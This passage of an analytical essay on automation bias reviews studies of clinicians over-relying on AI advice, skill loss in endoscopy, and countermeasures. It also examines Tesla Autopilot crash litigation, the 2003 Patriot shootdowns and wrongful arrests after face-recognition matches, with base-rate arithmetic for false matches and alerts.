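In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment with 27 radiologists that tested whether experienced operators notice when a system is wrong. Sánchez considers it the clearest measurement of automation bias in medicine. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks, after seeing a rating for each that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had made up these ratings. They made the first ten correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

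Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* examined a similar question with brain scans and got a different answer. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) with and without an AI system that sometimes marked harmless features.

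| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly: suggestion right, then wrong | Scans rated unremarkable: without AI, then with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7%, then 19.8% | 63.3%, then 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3%, then 24.8% | 60.0%, then 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3%, then 45.5% | 63.3%, then 63.3% |

The very experienced readers rated as many scans unremarkable with the false findings as without them. Each percentage for the brain scans comes from only 30 ratings, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The tasks also differed: a mark on a scan shows the reader where to look, and an expert may be able to see that the marked vessel is normal, whereas a BI-RADS rating is a judgement about the whole image, with no single feature to inspect. Experience may protect people mainly when the output is easy to verify, which would fit Fok and Weld's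 argument about explanations, but neither study tested this.

Conversational systems give doctors a whole diagnosis, and checking a diagnosis can take as much reasoning as making it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. Its 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases using ordinary reference sources and, optionally, ChatGPT-4o's advice. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three cases.

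Physicians given sound advice scored an average of 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 per cent of cases with sound advice and 76.1 per cent with flawed advice. These averages include the three cases without planted errors. NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, also reports that only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT. The effect on a physician who read a wrong answer was therefore probably larger than 14 points.

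The trial's conclusion that automation bias caused the whole difference is too strong, because the trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group that worked without advice. Some physicians given flawed advice may have done no worse than they would have done alone, and only missed the help that the other group received. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't make them immune to automation bias, but it can't show how much the training helped.

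Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring but narrower. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which some specialists saw patients whom a chatbot had helped to prepare for the visit. A classifier did little better than chance at telling these specialists' notes from those of specialists without the chatbot, and the researchers found no significant differences in how the two groups took histories, made diagnoses, ordered tests or planned treatment. This is good evidence that the specialists didn't routinely copy the chatbot. It is much weaker evidence of what they did on the rare occasions when the chatbot was wrong, because a few bad decisions would hardly alter the notes as a whole.

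### Fluent answers and shared responsibility

Operators judge advice partly by how it looks. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, using CORA, a system they built to answer medical questions with citations from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

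When CORA was wrong, the physicians most likely to adopt its answer were those who thought a citation supported it, even though citations are supposed to help readers catch errors. Physicians who had been right at first kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no supporting citation, but in only 8 of 23 when they believed a citation supported CORA's wrong answer. The numbers are small, and because the researchers didn't assign the citations at random, physicians who already half-believed the wrong answer may have been more inclined both to see support for it and to switch.

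A system can also change how sure people feel without changing their answer. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons radiology residents gave for revising their assessments after seeing an AI system's output. When they changed the rating itself, they gave mixed reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement. A doctor who feels surer has less reason to look again or ask a colleague, and this effect won't show up in a study that counts only changed answers.

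People can over-rely on AI systems without trusting machines more than they trust other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same wrong advice and attributed it to either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. People who are unsure tend to follow confident advice, and conversational AI gives a lot of it.

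Another explanation is that an operator with an automated aid feels less responsible for the result, much as a member of a group may leave work to the others. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, gave the flight task to two-person crews as well as to people working alone. The crews missed unannounced events and followed wrong recommendations just as often as individuals did, which suggests that the second person did not add an independent check. Each member may have left the checking to the other or to the computer, but the two may also have made the same mistake for other reasons.

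Researchers have tested whether people check automation more when they must answer for their results. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These students made fewer omission and commission errors. But *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), an earlier experiment with professional pilots, found no benefit from accountability that the researchers imposed. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and made fewer errors, though they may have been more careful to begin with. Professional pilots already answer for their flights, so an experimenter's instruction may add little, and the same is likely true of nurses and judges. An operator who expects punishment for following bad advice may also start to reject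 good advice.

### Loss of skill

An operator who rarely works without a system may become less able to do so. Budzyń and colleagues examined this in 2025 at four endoscopy centres in Poland that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspicious tissue on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that doctors performed without the AI, in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

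Before AI was introduced, 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unassisted colonoscopies (28.4 per cent). After it was introduced, they did so in 145 of 648 unassisted colonoscopies (22.4 per cent). The lower detection rate was still associated with AI after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

The study was observational and compared two periods, so something other than the AI may have changed between them. Sánchez mentions the season, trends over time and a different mix of patients as possibilities. For example, if doctors used the AI for patients at higher risk, the patients left for unassisted colonoscopy would have had fewer adenomas to find. The lower detection rate also doesn't prove that the endoscopists had lost skill. They may have been as skilled as before but less attentive when no marks appeared on the screen, in which case the problem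 might disappear once they got used to working without the AI again. Three months is also too short to show a lasting loss.

Some evidence points the other way for people who are still learning. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared endoscopists trained with such AI to endoscopists trained conventionally, and reported that the AI-trained group performed better on quality measures in later colonoscopies. The study was retrospective and included only six endoscopists. Trainees may learn what adenomas look like by seeing the AI mark them, while experts may only learn to wait for the mark. Neither study is strong enough to establish this difference.

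If skill does fade, it causes harm even when the AI is available. An operator who has lost the skill to recognise the system's errors will catch fewer of them when she checks its output, and she may eventually have little reason to check at all.

### Countermeasures and their costs

Researchers have tried to break this pattern by making operators record a decision before they see the system's output, so that it can't shape their first impression. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who had to decide first became more attached to their own answers but no better at telling good advice from bad. They agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. They also found the AI less useful, though deciding first didn't make them slower.

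The physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues also answered first, and many still gave up correct answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Because every physician followed the same order, the study can't show whether they would have done even worse if they had seen CORA's answer first. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, did compare different ways of working, among 70 clinicians. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises this research, diagnosis improved over conventional resources both when the AI gave the first opinion and when it gave the second. This suggests either order can help when the AI is usually right, but whether deciding first protects people when it is wrong is a separate question.

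The CORA study can also be used to estimate the effect of making physicians more sceptical of all advice from the system. Physicians made 171 decisions in which they were wrong at first and CORA was right, and 48 in which they were right at first and CORA was wrong. If a warning made them ten percentage points less likely to switch to CORA's answer in both situations, they would avoid about 5 errors but miss about 17 corrections. The warning would do more harm than good unless the avoided errors were more than three times as harmful as the missed corrections. A useful countermeasure has to make people more sceptical specifically of wrong advice.

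Temporarily returning a task to manual control has worked better in laboratory tests. In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy used the same three flight tasks as in 1993 and again found that people missed most of the automation's failures. Halfway through the second session, some participants did the engine task by hand for ten minutes. When the automation resumed, they caught significantly more of its failures than people who had used it throughout. The benefit lasted for the rest of the experiment, which was less than an hour, so the study doesn't show how often a nurse or driver would need a period of manual control.

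Having an operator handle some cases alone can add errors when the system is much more accurate than she is. Suppose the system errs once in 1,000 cases, the operator errs once in 20 when unaided, and the deployer gives her one case in 20 to handle alone. In every 1,000 cases, she will handle 50 and make 2.5 errors on average, while the system would have made about one error in all 1,000. The practice therefore causes more errors than it could prevent, unless somebody compares her answers with the system's before acting on them. With that check, she would decide a sample of cases before seeing the system's answers, which would keep her in practice and give the deployer a record of what she would have done unaided. The manual cases would still take up her time, and some tasks, such as steering a car on a motorway, leave no time to compare answers.

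A third approach is to show operators how uncertain each output is, so they can focus on the doubtful cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested this in 2026 with 72 physicians who had training in AI. They diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a percentage and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The percentage and colour were based on the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

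The group with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging because the signals point to particular cases, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The trial also tested the two signals together, so it can't show which one helped. The method depends on the other models detecting the errors, and they may be better at detecting those planted by a researcher than those language models make on their own, since several models can make the same mistake. A green light beside a shared mistake could make doctors more likely to accept it, as the citations seem to have done with CORA. Each recommendation also needs three further assessments, which cost money and may take time.

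Showing people a model's confidence has not always improved their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that it helped people trust the model more when it was likely to be right and less when it was likely to be wrong, but their final decisions were no more accurate. The researchers suggested that people must also have information the model lacks, since an operator who learns that an output is doubtful can't improve on it if her own answer is equally doubtful. A nurse at the bedside often has such information, because she can see that the patient is confused and clammy.

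Training has had mixed results as well. In the crew experiment of 2000, teaching participants about automation bias reduced their commission errors but not their omission errors. The two kinds of error may have different causes. Someone who knows about automation bias can question a recommendation when it appears, but when the system misses a problem, nothing prompts her to check. She has to keep looking at patients or gauges that the system has not flagged, and whether she can do that depends largely on how much other work the deployer has given her.

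## Misuse in practice: driver assistance, air defence and face recognition

Real accidents happen without experimental controls, so investigators have to establish from logs, documents and testimony what the system did, what the operator expected it to do, and what the developer or deployer had led the operator to believe. An apparent case of misuse can turn out to be something else once these facts are known. Examples include a car crash in Florida, two aircraft that American missile crews shot down in 2003, and a series of arrests after face-recognition searches.

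### The Key Largo crash

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to The Daily Record's *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the SUV. Benavides Leon died, and Angulo survived with severe injuries.

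Tesla's Autopilot combines a cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows down for a vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), spent almost two years analysing the system in detail. According to its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), Tesla classes Autopilot as "Level 2" automation, which means that the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises it constantly.

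The fullest account of what the system did that night comes from Tesla (2025), which had an interest in the outcome and was asking the court to overturn the jury's verdict. On its account, every part of the system worked as designed. Tesla wrote that McGee had been pressing the accelerator for at least the last 20 seconds. This overrode the cruise control, so it would not brake, while Autosteer kept steering. Emergency braking was a separate feature, and in 2019 it responded only to the rear of a vehicle ahead in the same lane. The car did detect the parked SUV, but with software that Tesla ran in the background to gather data and that could not steer or brake.

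McGee testified that he believed the car would brake if something was in front of it, though he knew things that should have made him doubt this. He had driven that road dozens of times, and he agreed that the car had stopped at the intersection's stop sign only because he pressed the brake. On earlier drives, Autopilot had locked him out for not keeping his hands on the wheel. His belief may still have been sincere, since a driver can know that a car ignores stop signs and still expect it to brake for an obstacle. In Lee and See's terms, his trust lacked specificity. He trusted the car to brake in general, but it could brake by itself only for some objects in some positions.

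The two sides disagree about what Tesla had led McGee to believe. Tesla points to its warnings about Autopilot's limits, which it says he neither read nor followed. *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that the victims' lawyers blame misleading claims about Autopilot's safety. At trial they used statements by Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, which the company says were about what cars would do in future. They also objected that Tesla let McGee activate Autopilot on that road, which they said was outside the conditions it was designed for. If a system switches on, a driver could easily assume that it can handle the road.

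McGee misused Autopilot by the expected-loss test, whichever side is right. He was travelling at 62 mph, about 28 metres per second, in the dark with a stop sign ahead, and he could have left the phone until later. What Tesla told him affects only Tesla's share of the fault.

In its motion, Tesla calls McGee the sole cause of the crash and notes his admission that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. It argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have avoided the collision at his speed with his foot on the accelerator. More than 70 models then offered driver assistance. Only one, a Cadillac with a hands-free system, restricted it to particular roads, and only four cars used cameras to check whether the driver was watching. Tesla also argues that almost any safety feature may embolden a few reckless drivers while protecting many others.

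If no car in 2019 could have braked in time, it is hard to fault Tesla for a car that didn't. But the plaintiffs also claimed that Autopilot's design made it too easy to stop watching the road, and the limits of braking technology don't rebut that claim. McGee's admission doesn't rebut it either, because an operator who misuses a system could nearly always have avoided the harm by paying attention. Tesla has a stronger argument when it questions whether a different design would have changed what happened, since drivers also reach for phones in cars with no automation. McGee's testimony that he trusted the car is evidence that he would have behaved differently in an ordinary one, but he had an obvious reason to want Tesla to share the blame.

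In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent at fault and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Judge Beth Bloom had earlier largely rejected Tesla's attempt to end the case before trial, in an opinion described in Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. She upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it.

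Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeal court. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups backed the company, arguing that the award could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). The appeal was still open in November 2026, when Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). As a fallback, Tesla argues that punitive damages can be no more than three times the compensation (Electrek, 2026, *Tesla has to pay historical 243 million judgement over autopilot crash*). With compensation of $42.3 million, the figure in Tesla's motion, that cap would reduce the total to about $169 million.

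### What other Autopilot crashes had in common

One driver's testimony can't show whether Autopilot tends to make people stop watching the road, but NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. It set aside 489 because the data was insufficient, another driver was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three groups.

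| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| The Tesla hit a vehicle, obstacle or person in its path, although an attentive driver had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe | 211 |
| The car lost its grip, for example on a wet road, and left the road | 145 |
| The driver's own steering switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident, and the car left the road | 111 |

The 211 frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 of them. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of those 109 crashes and for at least ten seconds in 19. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents where investigators could trace the driver's response, the driver did not brake, or braked less than a second before impact. In July 2023, for example, a Tesla travelling at highway speed in Warrenton,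 Virginia, hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash.

These drivers and McGee had all passed Autopilot's test of attention. The car detected McGee's hands on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds. But a hand on the wheel is poor evidence of where the driver is looking, and a driver who gets no warning may conclude that he is paying enough attention.

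In the accidental-override crashes, drivers seem to have relied on Autosteer after it had switched off, while the cruise control kept the car moving. NHTSA studied 55 of these crashes in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the override. Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer by hand, and switched Autosteer off if they steered anyway. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested instead paused their lane-keeping and then resumed it. The agency thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

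It also criticised the name "Autopilot" because, unlike other makers' terms such as "assist", it does not imply a shared task. It concluded that Tesla had combined weak checks on attention with a system that drivers could use very freely. This created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the car could do, which led to foreseeable misuse. The finding supports Parasuraman and Riley's claim that abuse by designers promotes misuse by operators.

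The crash figures can't show, however, how often people using Autopilot stop watching the road, because the sample leaves out attentive drivers who braked in time. NHTSA also didn't compare these crashes with similar ones in cars without driver assistance, where many drivers were presumably not looking either. The agency could not establish a reliable crash rate, partly because Tesla largely receives data only on crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags go off in only about 18 per cent of crashes reported to the police.

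In court, Tesla objected that NHTSA had reached its view five years after McGee's crash, in an investigation that the crash had not prompted. But Tesla itself had said, when it recalled about two million cars in December 2023, that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". In April 2024, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem.

### A death that may not involve misuse

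On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, at more than 70 mph and crashed into a house, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told police that he had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), another Level 2 system. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), released in July, states that he had engaged the system but then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

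The Texas driver overrode his car's system by pressing the accelerator, but by Tesla's account McGee was pressing his too, so pressing the pedal doesn't by itself distinguish the cases. They differ in the evidence of reliance. McGee said he expected the car to brake. The Texas driver, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, said he had switched the system on while changing the music and then "passed out". If he lost consciousness with his foot on the pedal, he made no decision about the system at that moment. If he had felt ill and carried on because he expected the car to cope, that would be misuse. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause. Prosecutors have charged the Texas driver with manslaughter, and Avila's family is suing both him and Tesla.

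A driver may also be blameless because the system failed. The Associated Press's *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026) lists other open NHTSA investigations. One concerns crashes in which Full Self-Driving did not alert drivers to take over in fog or other poor visibility. Another covers 58 incidents in which cars using the system reportedly broke traffic laws. Whether any of these drivers misused the system depends largely on whether they had time to react.

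### Patriot batteries in 2003

The crews of American Patriot missile batteries in the 2003 Iraq war had fewer options than drivers, who usually choose whether to switch a system on and can turn their attention back to the road. A Patriot battery tracks airborne objects by radar, classifies them partly by how they fly, and can fire with little human involvement. Its software did not use machine learning, but that made little difference to the crew's task.

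On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. Ten days later, the system classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and another battery shot it down, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the Tornado's loss. The Patriot system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the battery's own. The system's criteria for identifying these missiles were based on the many available worldwide, and the inquiry judged them much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its approach to the base. The battery sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer, but the Tornado did not respond,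 and the inquiry suspected a fault in the aircraft's equipment. The battery's crew also lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them because some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

The crew believed a missile was coming at them, and they had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had concentrated on generic threats and had not prepared them to identify false alarms. According to the inquiry, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had held their fire, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

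The crew relied on the classification more than was justified, but it is hard to say that they should have known better. If the label had been right, waiting could have killed them. To doubt it, they needed to know how easily a friendly aircraft could receive the same label, and nobody had taught them that. The people who set the criteria, designed the training and put the battery into service without its communications made the larger mistakes, so in the 1997 terminology the loss of the Tornado was mostly abuse.

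In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Department of Defense, credited Patriot with success against ballistic missiles. The batteries engaged nine, and destroyed eight for certain and probably the ninth. But the board also found that the batteries operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack, when people can't keep up, but in 2003 there were few missiles and a great many friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

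The board also noted that there had been many opportunities for error. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a region with about 60 Patriot batteries, so the batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so 3 million times and one observation in a million ended in a shootdown, the expected number of shootdowns would be three, even though almost every crew would go through the whole war without seeing a mistake. If the nine missiles and the two aircraft were the only targets, nearly a fifth of the targets were friendly. When real enemies are rare, a large share of the targets identified as hostile can be friendly even if the error rate is very low.

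### What a face-recognition match is worth

Police face recognition searches pose the same problem on a larger scale. The software compares a suspect's face with every photograph in a collection and returns those it scores as most similar. One such system, run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office in Florida, held tens of millions of mugshots and driving-licence photographs at its peak in 2021. More than 260 agencies could use it, according to Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*.

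Suppose that the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. A search of 10 million photographs will then return, on average,

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10 innocent candidates.

If the offender is also in the collection and the software finds him, there are 11 candidates. With no other evidence, each has a 1 in 11 (about 9 per cent) chance of being the offender. If the offender isn't in the collection, every candidate is innocent.

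The next table shows how the result changes with the size of the collection and the error rate. It assumes that the offender is always in the collection and that the software always finds him, which favours the software.

| False-match rate | Photographs searched | Average number of innocent candidates | Share of candidates who are offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% |
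| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 million | 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 1 million | 50 million | 50 | 2% |
| 1 in 100 million | 10 million | 0.1 | 91% |

A detective who has seen the software work well on a small local collection may therefore trust it far too much on a national one.

Looking only at the highest-scoring candidate can still lead to the wrong person, because when the offender is missing from the collection, the top candidate is the innocent person who looks most like him. If half of all offenders are in the collection, and the software always ranks them first, the top candidate is the wrong person in half of all searches.

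### Angela Lipps and the checks police skipped

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail after one such search. Much of the detail comes from the complaint in her lawsuit, which no court has yet tested. The entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy summarises Fox News's reporting on the sequence of events in *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?*

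In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake identity cards to steal from banks in Fargo and West Fargo, North Dakota. Police allegedly ran a photograph from one of the fake cards through Clearview AI, a commercial face-recognition service, which returned Lipps as a match. A fake card may show someone other than its user, so even a correct match might not have identified the thief.

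The West Fargo police saw this match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, but a Fargo detective sought a warrant for Lipps's arrest. The complaint alleges that the police presented the match as a positive identification and did not disclose that nobody had verified it. US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after a neighbour's children. She says she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail without bail and without anyone interviewing her. The authorities then moved her to North Dakota, where she faced eight felony charges. Prosecutors dropped them all on 24 December, 163 days after her arrest. By then she had lost her home, her car and her belongings.

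Several ordinary checks could have cleared her. According to the complaint, her travel and financial records would have shown that she was in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. She has a neck tattoo, unlike the woman in the surveillance footage. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* also reports the complaint's claims that no witness from the banks had identified her and that she had never been to North Dakota. In March 2026, the city and its police acknowledged errors in the investigation.

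The detective's beliefs about the match are unknown, but nobody appears to have encouraged him to rely on it alone. Clearview describes its results as leads, and according to the complaint, policies in West Fargo and the state of North Dakota forbid officers to rely exclusively on them. In the Key Largo case, by contrast, the developer chose a name that overstated what the system could do, and Patriot crews were trained to trust their system. If the allegations are true, Lipps's arrest is a clearer case of misuse than either. The organisations around the detective still bear some responsibility, because a written rule has little effect if an officer can obtain a warrant without showing that he has followed it.

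Other recent cases are similar. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) describes Jalil Richardson's arrest over the sale of a stolen car. Common Dreams reported on Robert Dillon's lawsuit, which concerns an attempt to lure a child at a McDonald's. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) covers Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom Kentucky police suspected of cheque fraud.

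| Person arrested | Investigating police | Time in custody | Evidence pointing the other way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angela Lipps | Fargo, North Dakota | More than five months from July 2025 | Financial and travel records; a tattoo the suspect lacked |
| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville, Florida | 86 days, ending in May 2026 | Time cards showing that he was at work; he lived 400 miles away |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | One night in August 2024 | The suspect was supposedly a regular customer; Dillon lived over 300 miles away |
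| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Florence, Kentucky | Jailed in 2024 | He later showed that he was not at the bank |

Richardson's case shows how little a check would have cost. The software had rated him an "85 percent match", which sounds like an 85 per cent chance of guilt. It is only a measure of how alike two images are, and a lookalike can score highly. Time cards from his job in Charlotte, North Carolina, showed that he was at work when the suspect sold the car in Jacksonville. Suppose that a call to an employer takes an hour and exposes nine in ten wrong matches. Suppose also that matches are right 99 times in 100, which is far better than the arithmetic of large searches suggests. Each call would still prevent, on average,

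0.01 × 0.9 × 86 × 24 ≈ 19 hours in jail.

That leaves out everything else Richardson says he lost, including his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

The police also showed a photo lineup to the man who had bought the car and to his brother. A lineup is a weak check on a face-recognition match, because the software picked the candidate for his resemblance to the offender. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Dillon, adds that police choose the other photographs for their similarity to the candidate, so he may look more like the offender than anyone else in the lineup does.

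The effect can be large. Each of the 11 candidates from the earlier search has odds of 1 to 10 of being the offender. If witnesses pick the real offender 60 per cent of the time, and an innocent suspect whom police found in some other way 5 per cent of the time, a positive identification at those rates would multiply the odds by 60/5 = 12 and raise the chance of guilt to about 55 per cent. But if witnesses pick an innocent lookalike 40 per cent of the time, the identification would multiply the odds by only 60/40 = 1.5, and the chance of guilt would be about 13 per cent. If work or bank records could rule out 95 per cent of innocent candidates and never rule out the offender, a candidate who was not ruled out would have about a 67 per cent chance of being guilty.

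A witness who confirms a face-recognition match may not have seen the crime. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after a face-recognition search led them to him. The person who picked him out of a photo lineup after the search had only watched the shop's surveillance video.

### Whether "lead only" rules have held

Police defend face recognition by saying that a match is a lead, which officers must then investigate. Jacksonville's sheriff, T. K. Waters, said in 2025 that if anyone offered him a match as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, he would probably throw them out of his office. There is a reasonable argument for this position, since a lead can point to an offender detectives would never otherwise have found. If they check every candidate properly, the innocent ones may never learn they were listed, and listing them is no worse than receiving the same number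 of mistaken tips from the public.

West Fargo's decision not to charge Lipps shows that the rule can work, since a neighbouring force acted on the same match. But the rule did not prevent the other arrests. According to Osorio's complaint, Florence police policy treats a match only as a source of leads. Richardson was in a Jacksonville jail the year after Waters made his remark. The sheriff's office replied that it was wrong to assume face recognition had been the deciding factor in his arrest, but the lineup was the only other investigative step that Reason identified.

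Rules against relying "solely" on a face recognition match have a weakness. An officer who adds a lineup has complied, although the lineup may add almost no evidence. Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams addresses this by barring arrests based only on a match, or only on a match followed by a lineup. It also requires independent evidence before police put a person found by face recognition into a lineup.

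In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit. The judge held that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective was not immune from the claim at this stage. The ruling did not decide what the detective actually did.

Nobody knows how often police break these rules. By June 2026, the ACLU had counted at least 15 wrongful arrests since 2019, and that September Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, a research group, put the number at 16 or more. Cases in which officers checked a match and dropped it rarely make the news, so the known cases make the rules seem to fail more often than they do. But an ACLU lawyer says that officers sometimes deliberately keep no record of using AI, which would hide some wrongful arrests.

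A judge reviewing a warrant application could catch an uncorroborated match before anyone goes to jail, but only if the application discloses that the match is uncorroborated. Lipps's complaint alleges that the police did not tell the judge who signed the warrant that nobody had verified the match, and Dillon's alleges that the officer left out evidence pointing to his innocence when applying for the warrant.

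## Disuse: why people ignore or switch off a system that would help them

Most candidates in a large face-recognition search are innocent, and most alerts for a rare condition are false, because true matches and true cases are rare. A detective who forgets this trusts the software too much. A nurse who has seen repeated false alerts can make the opposite mistake and ignore a correct one. Parasuraman and Riley argued that the false alarms behind much disuse often arise because designers set the alert threshold without considering the base rate, which is how common the condition is among all cases examined. People also neglect systems that seldom raise false alarms.

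### Why most alerts for a rare condition are false

Suppose software checks 100,000 patients for a condition that one in 1,000 of them has. It alerts for 99 per cent of those who have it and, wrongly, for 5 per cent of those who don't.

- 100 patients have the condition, and the software alerts for 99 of them.
- 99,900 patients don't have it, and the software alerts for 5 per cent of them, or 4,995.
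- The software therefore raises 99 + 4,995 = 5,094 alerts, of which 99, or about 1.9 per cent, are true.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer. It divides the probability of a true alert by the probability of any alert:

(0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019

The software is rarely wrong about any one patient, but 999 patients don't have the condition for every one who does, so even a small error rate among those 999 means that most alerts are false.

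The developer can raise the alert threshold so that the software alerts only on stronger evidence. Suppose it then catches 90 per cent of true cases and raises false alarms for 1 per cent of the other patients. It will produce 90 true alerts and 999 false ones, so about 8.3 per cent of its alerts will be true. But it will miss 10 of the 100 true cases instead of 1, and only a better detector can reduce both kinds of error.

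The share of true alerts also depends heavily on where the hospital uses the software.

| Patients who have the condition | True alerts, low threshold (99% caught, 5% false alarms) | True alerts, high threshold (90% caught, 1% false alarms) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| 1 in 100 | 17% | 48% |
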